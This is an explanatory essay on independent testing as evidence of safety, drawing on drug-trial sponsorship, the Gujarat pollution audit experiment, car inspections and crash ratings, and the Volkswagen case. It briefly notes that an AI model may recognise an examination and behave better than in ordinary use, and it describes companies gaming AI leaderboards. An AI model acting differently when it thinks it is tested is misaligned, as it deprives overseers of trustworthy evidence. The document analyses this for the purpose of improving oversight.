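# Independent oversight and third-party testing as evidence that a new technology is safe

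## What third-party testing is and when its results count as evidence

In third-party testing, a person or body that neither makes nor buys a product measures it to find out whether it has a stated property, such as being safe in a given use. In the United States, for example, federal rules require independent laboratories to test children's products, and an outside certifier decides whether an appliance can carry the ENERGY STAR label, according to the government primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Outsiders also test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but under looser arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

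Outside testing is appealing because a buyer or an insurer usually cannot examine the product, and the company that can has a stake in the result. Whether the outside tester's findings are more reliable than the company's depends on information that a certificate seldom includes, such as how much of the product the tester saw and what would have been done with a bad result.

### Parties and kinds of check

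The terms first, second and third party come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for terms in this field, classifies checks by who carries them out. The maker is the first party and the customer is the second. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. If a company hires a consultant to carry out its internal audits and directs the work, the audits are still first-party, because control of the work matters more than whose name is on the report.

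The standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. This leaves out money, so a laboratory that is legally separate from a maker can meet the definition even if it gets its income from the maker's fees. For judging evidence, it is more useful to call a tester independent only when its pay, future work and freedom to publish do not depend on the result pleasing the company. ISO/IEC lists regulators as second parties because they represent consumers, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat the British and American government institutes that test AI models as third parties. The second usage fits better here, since a government laboratory neither makes nor buys the product.

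People often use the words for the checks themselves interchangeably, but they cover different work.

| Activity | What it consists of | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring one or more properties by a set procedure | A laboratory measures the lead in a toy's paint |
| Audit | Checking a company's claims, records or practices against a standard, with or without testing | An accountant compares a firm's books with its bank statements |
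| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product meets stated requirements | An outside body confirms that a refrigerator qualifies for an energy label |
| Accreditation | A higher body's formal recognition that a tester is competent and impartial | A national body approves a laboratory to test electrical goods |
| Oversight | Standing authority to examine a company or product and to demand changes | A health inspector enters a restaurant and closes its kitchen |

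A test produces a measurement, and someone still has to decide which claims it supports. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested to a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. However well the laboratory does its work, the result cannot provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe. For AI, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing what a company claims with what somebody tested. It applies this method to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. It concludes that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and does little to support the claim that the model reasons like a graduate scientist in general. Similarly, passing a safety test is evidence only about the hazards the tester looked for.

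### Why a maker's own tests count for less

A company gains when its product passes a test, and it loses sales or months of time when the product fails. This pressure can affect testing even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe how release deadlines push a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early.

Medicine has the best statistics on this because researchers have compared large numbers of studies by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, and company-sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment.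 The data on harms were too limited to show a difference either way.

These figures do not show how much of the gap is due to bias. A company may prefer to sponsor trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, and that alone would produce more favourable results. The same uncertainty applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which reports results favouring the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. An experiment can remove this uncertainty, and one in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors report differently when the way they are chosen and paid changes.

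The maker also chooses what to test and what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter, even when outsiders run the test. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. According to the paper, the ranking's operators let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of this kind of gain is luck, because every score contains random error and the highest of ten is likely to be one that the error raised. In the paper's experiments on the live site, even entering near-identical models several times brought an advantage.

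A company can leave a subject out of its own reports entirely. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored published evaluations of AI models from 0 to 3 for detail on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found third-party studies by searching for work on each subject, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure detail, not accuracy. The paper's interviews are better evidence of selective reporting. One employee of a commercial developer said of environmental effects that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything."

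Even when a maker doesn't want to hide anything, its testers tend to share its designers' assumptions. *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes a case from the space station. NASA had hired a separate contractor to check the software, including the written requirements for recovering from faults on a communications line. The contractor's analysts turned the requirements into a table of conditions, then into a formal model, and used a tool to look for contradictions. They found many combinations of conditions for which the document prescribed more than one response. This happened because the software had to run the checks in the order they were listed to work correctly, but the document didn't say so. A reader who already knew the intended order could easily miss the omission.

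Easterbrook compares such a check to a second medical opinion and divides its independence into three parts. Managerial independence lets the checkers decide where to look, and financial independence means that the developer cannot restrict their budget. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the product and preferably use different tools. The space station contractor protected its technical independence by never giving the developers its own models to use in place of the original requirements. It feared being drawn into design work that it would later have to judge.

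*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* reports some experimental evidence that independent checking helps. A NASA-funded study gave two groups the same requirements but assigned independent checkers to only one. The group with checkers found its errors earlier and took less time to remove them. But because the study compared only two groups, differences between the people in them could account for much of the result.

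### The case for the maker's knowledge

The maker knows the product best. It has the design records and the engineers who know why each part was designed as it was, and it can test for months, while an outside tester has days. Some facts can come only from the maker. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' reports said anything about the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outside researchers had done little to fill the gap, because evidence on the subject depends on what developers disclose. An outsider can also waste effort on harmless quirks and miss a fault that any of the engineers would have pointed out.

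More independent assessors therefore tend to know less about the technology they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues argue that an AI company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflict of interest but often lack the access they need to judge risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not given evaluators access to developers' live internal systems. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, describes the same tension by type of auditor. Internal auditors have product-specific skill and ready access but serve private interests. Auditors whom the company selects can add staff flexibly but have a reason to be lenient if they want to be selected again. Public bodies are subject to public scrutiny and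 can have legal powers of access, but they are slow to move resources and may have to build their expertise from nothing. These are idealised types from the auditing literature, and the study did not measure which regime works best.

The conflict can be avoided. NASA's checkers received draft documents throughout development and reported to the agency and the developer at the same time. By Easterbrook's figures, this cost about $3.2 million a year for the space shuttle's software, compared with roughly $700 million for each mission. But NASA was the customer and could write access into the contract. The public has no such contract with a company whose product may harm it, so access depends on the company's goodwill or on law.

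### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much these defects matter. The rule gives the probability of something after new evidence, starting from its probability beforehand. For a product that has passed a test it reads:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given". To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of products of some type have a serious flaw and that products without one always pass. Out of 1,000 products, 200 have a flaw and 800 do not.

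If 200 of 1,000 products are flawed, a good tester that catches 90% of the flaws will fail 180 of the flawed products and pass the other 20, along with all 800 sound ones. Of the 820 products that pass, 20 are flawed, or 2.4%. A product that passes is therefore about an eighth as likely to be flawed as an untested one, which has a 20% chance.

If the same tester can examine only half of the possible flaws, and flaws are equally common in both halves, it catches 45% of the 200 flawed products (90% of half), or 90 products. The other 110 pass, so 12.1% of the 910 products that pass are flawed. The even spread is a generous assumption, because a maker that knows which half the tester cannot examine has less reason to take care there.

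Finally, suppose the tester also keeps quiet about half of the flawed products it finds, perhaps because it wants next year's contract. It finds 90, reports 45 and lets 45 through. The flawed products that pass now number 110 + 45 = 155 out of 955 passes, or 16.2%. A buyer who knew nothing of the test would have put the risk at 20%, so the certificate is only weak evidence of safety, though it looks the same as the good tester's.

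All three results depend on the share of flawed products that the tester both catches and reports, which is 90% in the first case, 45% in the second and 22.5% in the third. Access, skill and candour multiply together to give this share, so reducing any one of them by the same proportion has the same effect. For example, a tester with full access that hid half of its findings would also leave a 12.1% risk.

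We can use the same calculation to weigh the maker's knowledge against its interest in hiding flaws. A maker that knows its product well might catch 95% of flaws but disclose only one in ten of its bad findings. It would find 190 flawed products and disclose 19, so 181 of the 981 products that pass would be flawed, or 18.5%. The candid outsider who could examine only half of the flaws gave better evidence, since 12.1% of the products that passed were flawed. The maker's evidence becomes better once it discloses about half of its bad findings, because it then reports 47.5% of flaws, compared with the outsider's 45%. The argument for outside testing therefore rests partly on a guess about how candid makers are, and penalties for concealment can change which evidence is better. This fits Carnahan and Phelps's advice that a maker's own declaration will do when little harm would follow from a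 faulty product, when the law punishes those who sell one, or when there is a working way to take it off the market.

### Why a reported failure holds up better

Poor access and suppressed findings, which made a pass nearly worthless as evidence in the example, do little to weaken a reported failure. Sound products never fail in the example, so a failure proves a flaw however little the tester saw. Real testers make mistakes, so suppose the tester wrongly fails 1% of sound products, or 8 of the 800. With full access, it reports 188 failures, of which 180 (95.7%) are real. With half the access and the same 8 mistakes, it reports 98, of which 90 (91.8%) are real. If it then suppresses half of the real failures and half of the mistaken ones, 49 reports remain and 45 are real, which is still 91.8%.

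A tester can find a flaw by looking in one right place, but has to look everywhere to rule flaws out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that tests of AI models by their outputs alone miss risks that deeper access would reveal. This is a good reason to doubt such a test when it finds no flaws. Companies sometimes answer critics by saying that outsiders did not see the whole system, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a flaw they did find.

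A maker's objection to a test result is sometimes fair, because an outsider may misread a behaviour that an engineer could easily explain. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, without influence over the conclusions. The weight of a result also depends on the tester's motive. A laboratory working for a rival gains when the product fails, so a failure it reports is suspect and a pass is stronger evidence than usual. A failure reported by a tester the maker pays is also strong evidence, because the tester had good reason not to report it.

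### Five questions for any outside test

Nobody knows what share of a real product's flaws a tester catches and reports. But an outsider can often find out how the parties arranged the test, and can use five questions to identify which parts of the arrangement affect that share or what the result can be used for.

1. Who chose the tester, and who paid? A tester that depends on the maker for its next contract has a reason to look less hard and to report less.

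2. What could the tester see and use? Access covers the product, internal records, staff and time, and it sets the share of flaws within the tester's reach.

3. Could the product recognise the test? Software in a car can detect the conditions of a laboratory, and an AI model may be able to tell an examination from ordinary use. If the product then behaves better than usual, a skilled and honest tester will pass it anyway.

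4. Who controlled publication? A maker that can delay a report, cut passages from it or pick among several results can turn a mixed record into a clean one.

5. What followed from a bad result? A flaw that a tester finds and publishes stays in the product until somebody repairs it or stops the sale, and a maker that expects neither has little reason to fix anything before the tester arrives.

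## The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Unlike the comparisons of drug trials by sponsor, the experiment randomly determined which plants chose and paid their own auditors. Engineers measured the same pollution a second time so that the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what plants emitted.

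### The audit market before the experiment

In 1996, after government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

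But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At least some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the requirement thrown out, on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

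### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Plants in the reformed group had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit, from a central pool of money raised for the study. A plant could no longer dismiss an auditor or hold back payment to get a better report.

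Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and by the same procedure. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but got no warning of the visits. In the first year, an inaccurate reading carried no stated penalty. In the second, the researchers tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

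Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The researchers used these visits to estimate false reporting in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed emissions at 408 of the plants.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

The results were starkest for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the colleges found 59%.

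A passing report was weak evidence that a plant met the limit. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, although 59 of every 100 were over the limit. Even if all 7 plants that failed were among those 59, the other 52 passed. A plant with a passing report therefore had at least a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random.

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. The clustering could have been innocent if plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, but then the colleges' readings would have clustered too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which makes sense if auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring.

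Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed group still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, where the colleges found 14%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

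Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges came unannounced, so some of the gap between their readings and the auditors' could reflect plants that polluted less when the auditor was there. But this cannot easily explain why the gap was much smaller in the reformed group, where plants had the same warning and more reason to act on it.

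The plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than those of the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants without further treatment of their waste water. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

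The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only at plants where a bad report was likely to lead to one of these penalties.

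### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the rechecks or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, which makes economic sense, although the experiment did not test it. An auditor whom nobody monitors can pocket a higher fee. Rechecks do less good if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and a randomly assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the measurements.

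Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. This timing is some further evidence, though weaker than the randomised comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks work even when the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after the colleges rechecked one of their clients, apparently because they realised someone might check those plants too.

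This kind of check works well for pollution because an engineer can return to the same outlet days later and take another sample. Levels vary from day to day, so one disagreement proves little, but that variation can't explain why an auditor's readings are lower than the rechecks on average across many samples. The colleges had also never audited the plants in the study and had no clients among them to protect. Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecking staff might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than the two years they studied.

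In 2012 the regulator formally approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped fund the study, also reports that the findings informed discussions at national level and among other state regulators. The adoption suggests that officials thought the scheme workable on a larger scale, but it does not provide a second measurement of its effect on emissions.

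### Car inspections and the freedom to go elsewhere

Drivers in New York State choose which licensed private station tests their car's emissions. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also do repairs, so a station that lost a driver could lose repair work worth far more than the test fee.

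Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for its model, age and mileage. On average 7% of cars failed, so this means slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The effect is tiny, and nobody retested the cars to show that the extra passes were false. But two comparisons make leniency a more convincing explanation. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. The effect also appeared only in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and older cars were allowed two incomplete self-checks when tested, while newer ones were allowed only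 one.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a pattern closer to the one in Gujarat, with the number of vehicle emissions results dropping suddenly at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

New York's stations may already have had so many rivals that one more made little difference. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, tested this idea in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. Using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, they compared pass rates before and after a new firm entered. Entry raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points, and the effect was largest in markets that previously had only one firm. When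 they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which already had several firms, they found almost no effect.

Chile's results come closer than the Gujarat experiment to separating the effect of choosing an inspector from the effect of paying one. Drivers paid for inspections both before and after a rival station arrived, but they could easily go elsewhere only afterwards. It appears that an inspector paid by the driver can still fail the car, as long as the driver has nowhere else to go. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose a single operator for each market or, failing that, assigning drivers to stations.

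They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a new firm entered. That figure is less certain than the pass rates because the government added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, and more cars could have raised pollution by themselves.

### Factory audits paid for by the buyer or the supplier

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Supply-chain audits are a near exception, because international brands often pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, though in other cases the factory or its agent pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used this variation in who pays to study 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors counted violations of rules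 on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety.

Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the result. They also found no sign in their interviews that brands made better-run factories pay. But who paid was not randomly assigned, and nobody reinspected the factories to check the auditors' findings, so it is uncertain whether the auditors overlooked violations or there were fewer to find.

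The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had little chance to pick a lenient auditor. The comparison is loose, since a count of violations and a false pollution reading are different measures, but it fits the evidence from Chile that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

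The number of violations found also depended on the auditors' history with the factory and their training. Audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before, even after the researchers allowed for factories' tendency to improve between audits. Training made a larger difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would find about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, which is more than the gap between buyer-paid and supplier-paid audits. A poorly trained independent auditor could therefore miss more violations than a well-trained auditor paid by the factory.

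Averages like these can hide how serious a missed violation can be. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting an international standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### The defence of company-paid auditing

Companies commonly pay their own auditors, even where mistakes can do serious harm. Makers of medical devices in Europe usually pay the notified bodies that assess their products, and American companies still hire their own financial auditors, although a 2002 law created a new body to oversee those auditors. One defence of the practice is that an auditor that passes bad companies will lose its reputation and then its clients.

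Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, tested this defence on 17 audit firms working under Gujarat's old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found, though a few firms were accurate. The accurate firms seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close or to install equipment.

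The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hire accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they will comply. If so, auditors do benefit from a reputation for honesty, but mainly with plants that have little to hide. Dirty plants, which the public most needs tested, can still hire lenient auditors.

Another defence relies on liability, since an auditor that can lose its licence has a reason to be honest whoever pays. Gujarat's auditors formally faced that threat, but it was weak because hardly anybody re-measured their samples. New York enforced its rules more actively, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues' data come partly from that year, so even this level of enforcement did not remove the signs of leniency. Because penalties depend on detection, there is reason to recheck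 auditors' work however they are paid.

Company-paid auditing can also be faster. Managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending back an auditor who already knows a factory saves time and money, though some violations appear to go unreported as a result, based on the study's figures. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year in fields such as finance, where learning a client's affairs takes a long time. In Chile, inspections became 26% shorter after a competitor entered, but other measures of service did not improve, and the inspectors may simply have been less thorough.

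Cost is a fairer objection, because the Gujarat reform nearly doubled the price of an audit. But the old price was low partly because it did not cover the measurements the plant was supposed to be paying for. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution-control equipment, and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth about $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative because the value of cleaner air and water is hard to estimate and the costs exclude what plants spent running the equipment.

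## Car testing: crash ratings and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

Insurers and consumer groups crash-test new models and publish safety ratings, which have no legal force but appear to have made cars safer. For exhaust pollution, a regulator must approve a model before the maker can sell it, and for years regulators based that approval on laboratory tests that followed a published procedure. Volkswagen got diesel cars through the American tests from 2009 to 2015 by programming them to detect when they were being tested.

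### Who pays for crash ratings and where the cars come from

The best-known private crash tester in the United States is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which the insurance industry supports, according to the car site Motor1. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they have little reason to want generous ratings. IIHS buys its test cars from dealers like any other customer, according to its *About our tests*. The carmaker doesn't have to agree to the test and can't supply a specially prepared car.

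IIHS also accepts some crash tests that makers run themselves, under the rules in *Verified Manufacturer Tests* (2024). It can then check a result by crashing the same model itself, as it did when it audited Honda's test of the Fit (IIHS, 2018). This safeguard is similar to the rechecks in Gujarat, because a maker that submits a flattering result risks having IIHS repeat the test.

Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers back Euro NCAP, the European equivalent, but it is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Each member organisation pays for tests of at least one model a year, and makers often pay for tests of their own cars, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. One reason, given in an older version of the Euro NCAP rules, is that makers want the star rating published at a convenient time, such as a model's launch.

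A carmaker that pays for its Euro NCAP test has less influence over it than the plants in Gujarat had over their audits. If a model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys the cars anonymously and identifies them to the maker only after they reach the laboratory, according to *The Car Selection Explained*. If not, it picks cars at random from early production. Under the *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever pays usually chooses the laboratory, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense. It also applies stricter selection to the maker's next two models, and waits until customers have had them for at least a month.

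A carmaker can ask for a retest after a bad result, and Euro NCAP then publishes only the new result. This resembles the private testing on Chatbot Arena, where companies could submit the best of several scores, except that a carmaker must first identify the cause of the bad result, put the improvement into production and arrange to update cars already built. A better second score should therefore mean a better car, though buyers see less of the model's history.

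Neither organisation can stop a sale. A car that met only the legal minimum would earn about one star out of five, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*. But buyers penalise bad ratings, and they seem to do so enough that makers pay to take part. About 90% of new cars sold in Europe have a valid rating. A maker gains little by staying away, since Euro NCAP's members can nominate any model on sale. If the maker then withholds technical data needed for part of the assessment, the car gets no score for that part.

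### Death rates in well-rated and badly rated cars

A crash rating is useful only if it predicts what happens to people on the road. In IIHS's moderate-overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Drivers of cars rated good in this test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, according to a bulletin from HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation. For the side-impact test, Automotive Fleet reports that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. That comparison included only cars with side airbags, so the airbags alone can't explain the difference.

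The difference is smaller for the newer small-overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 11% lower for cars rated acceptable and 5% lower for cars rated marginal, but the last figure was not statistically significant, according to the abstract of *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*.

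The 12% figure probably understates how well the test predicts deaths in small-overlap crashes. Federal data do not identify these crashes, so the researchers had to count every frontal crash. IIHS had earlier estimated that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the moderate-overlap test. If a quarter of the deaths came from small-overlap crashes and the better design helped only in those, it would have to prevent almost half of those deaths (12 ÷ 25 = 48%) to lower the total by 12%. This calculation is rough because a stronger passenger compartment may help in other crashes too.

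These studies compare cars that people chose to buy, and careful drivers may choose safer cars. The small-overlap researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. They also counted deaths per crash, which removes the advantage of drivers who crash less often. Still, cars with good ratings may be better in ways the test does not measure, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings work. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles.

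A small car may also be less safe than a large one with the same good rating. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* explains that the institute's frontal tests send each car into a stationary barrier. The energy of the crash therefore depends on the car's own weight, but on the road a small car may collide with a much heavier one.

### Designing to the small-overlap test

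IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012, when almost every new car already had a good rating in the moderate-overlap test. In a small-overlap crash, the front corner of the car hits something like a tree or another vehicle, and the impact largely misses the main structure that would absorb it. At first the institute tested only the driver's side, because the passenger seat is often empty. About 10% of the first models tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

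The institute then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the front structure look the same on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
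| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 also did much worse on the passenger's side, although engineers saw no difference between the two sides after removing the bumper covers. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

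Some of the lower ratings in the table don't show that a carmaker designed to the test. The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be due to chance. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side of any car.

The best evidence that the test shaped the designs comes from a spot check in which IIHS ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both would have earned a good rating. Makers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on that side and testers run the moderate-overlap test there. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it ran it on the driver's side. The RAV4 was strong on both sides in the moderate-overlap test but weak on the passenger's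 side in a small-overlap crash.

None of this broke any rules, and the institute had even encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who assumed a good rating covered both front seats would have been wrong about most of these cars, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and required a good or acceptable one for its 2018 top award. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS (2017). Midsize cars differ from the seven SUVs, so a later round of small SUVs is a closer comparison. Five of the seven vehicles in that round were rated good, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned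 a good rating on both sides.

A test no longer helps buyers choose once every car passes it, so the tester has to find something else to test. IIHS has since added a whiplash test. Auto Dealer Today lists the whiplash ratings for 18 small SUVs, of which four were rated good and three poor. One of those rated poor was the Hyundai Tucson, the model that had done best on the passenger's side in 2016.

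When a maker reinforces a car's corner to pass a crash test, the reinforcement stays in the car and protects people, though only in the kinds of crash the tester chose. With software, a maker can also make the product behave well during the test and worse afterwards.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, it described how it obtained these certificates in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. A carmaker applied by sending the EPA its results from the published federal test and a description of any device that changed how the emissions controls worked. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens those controls in normal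 driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

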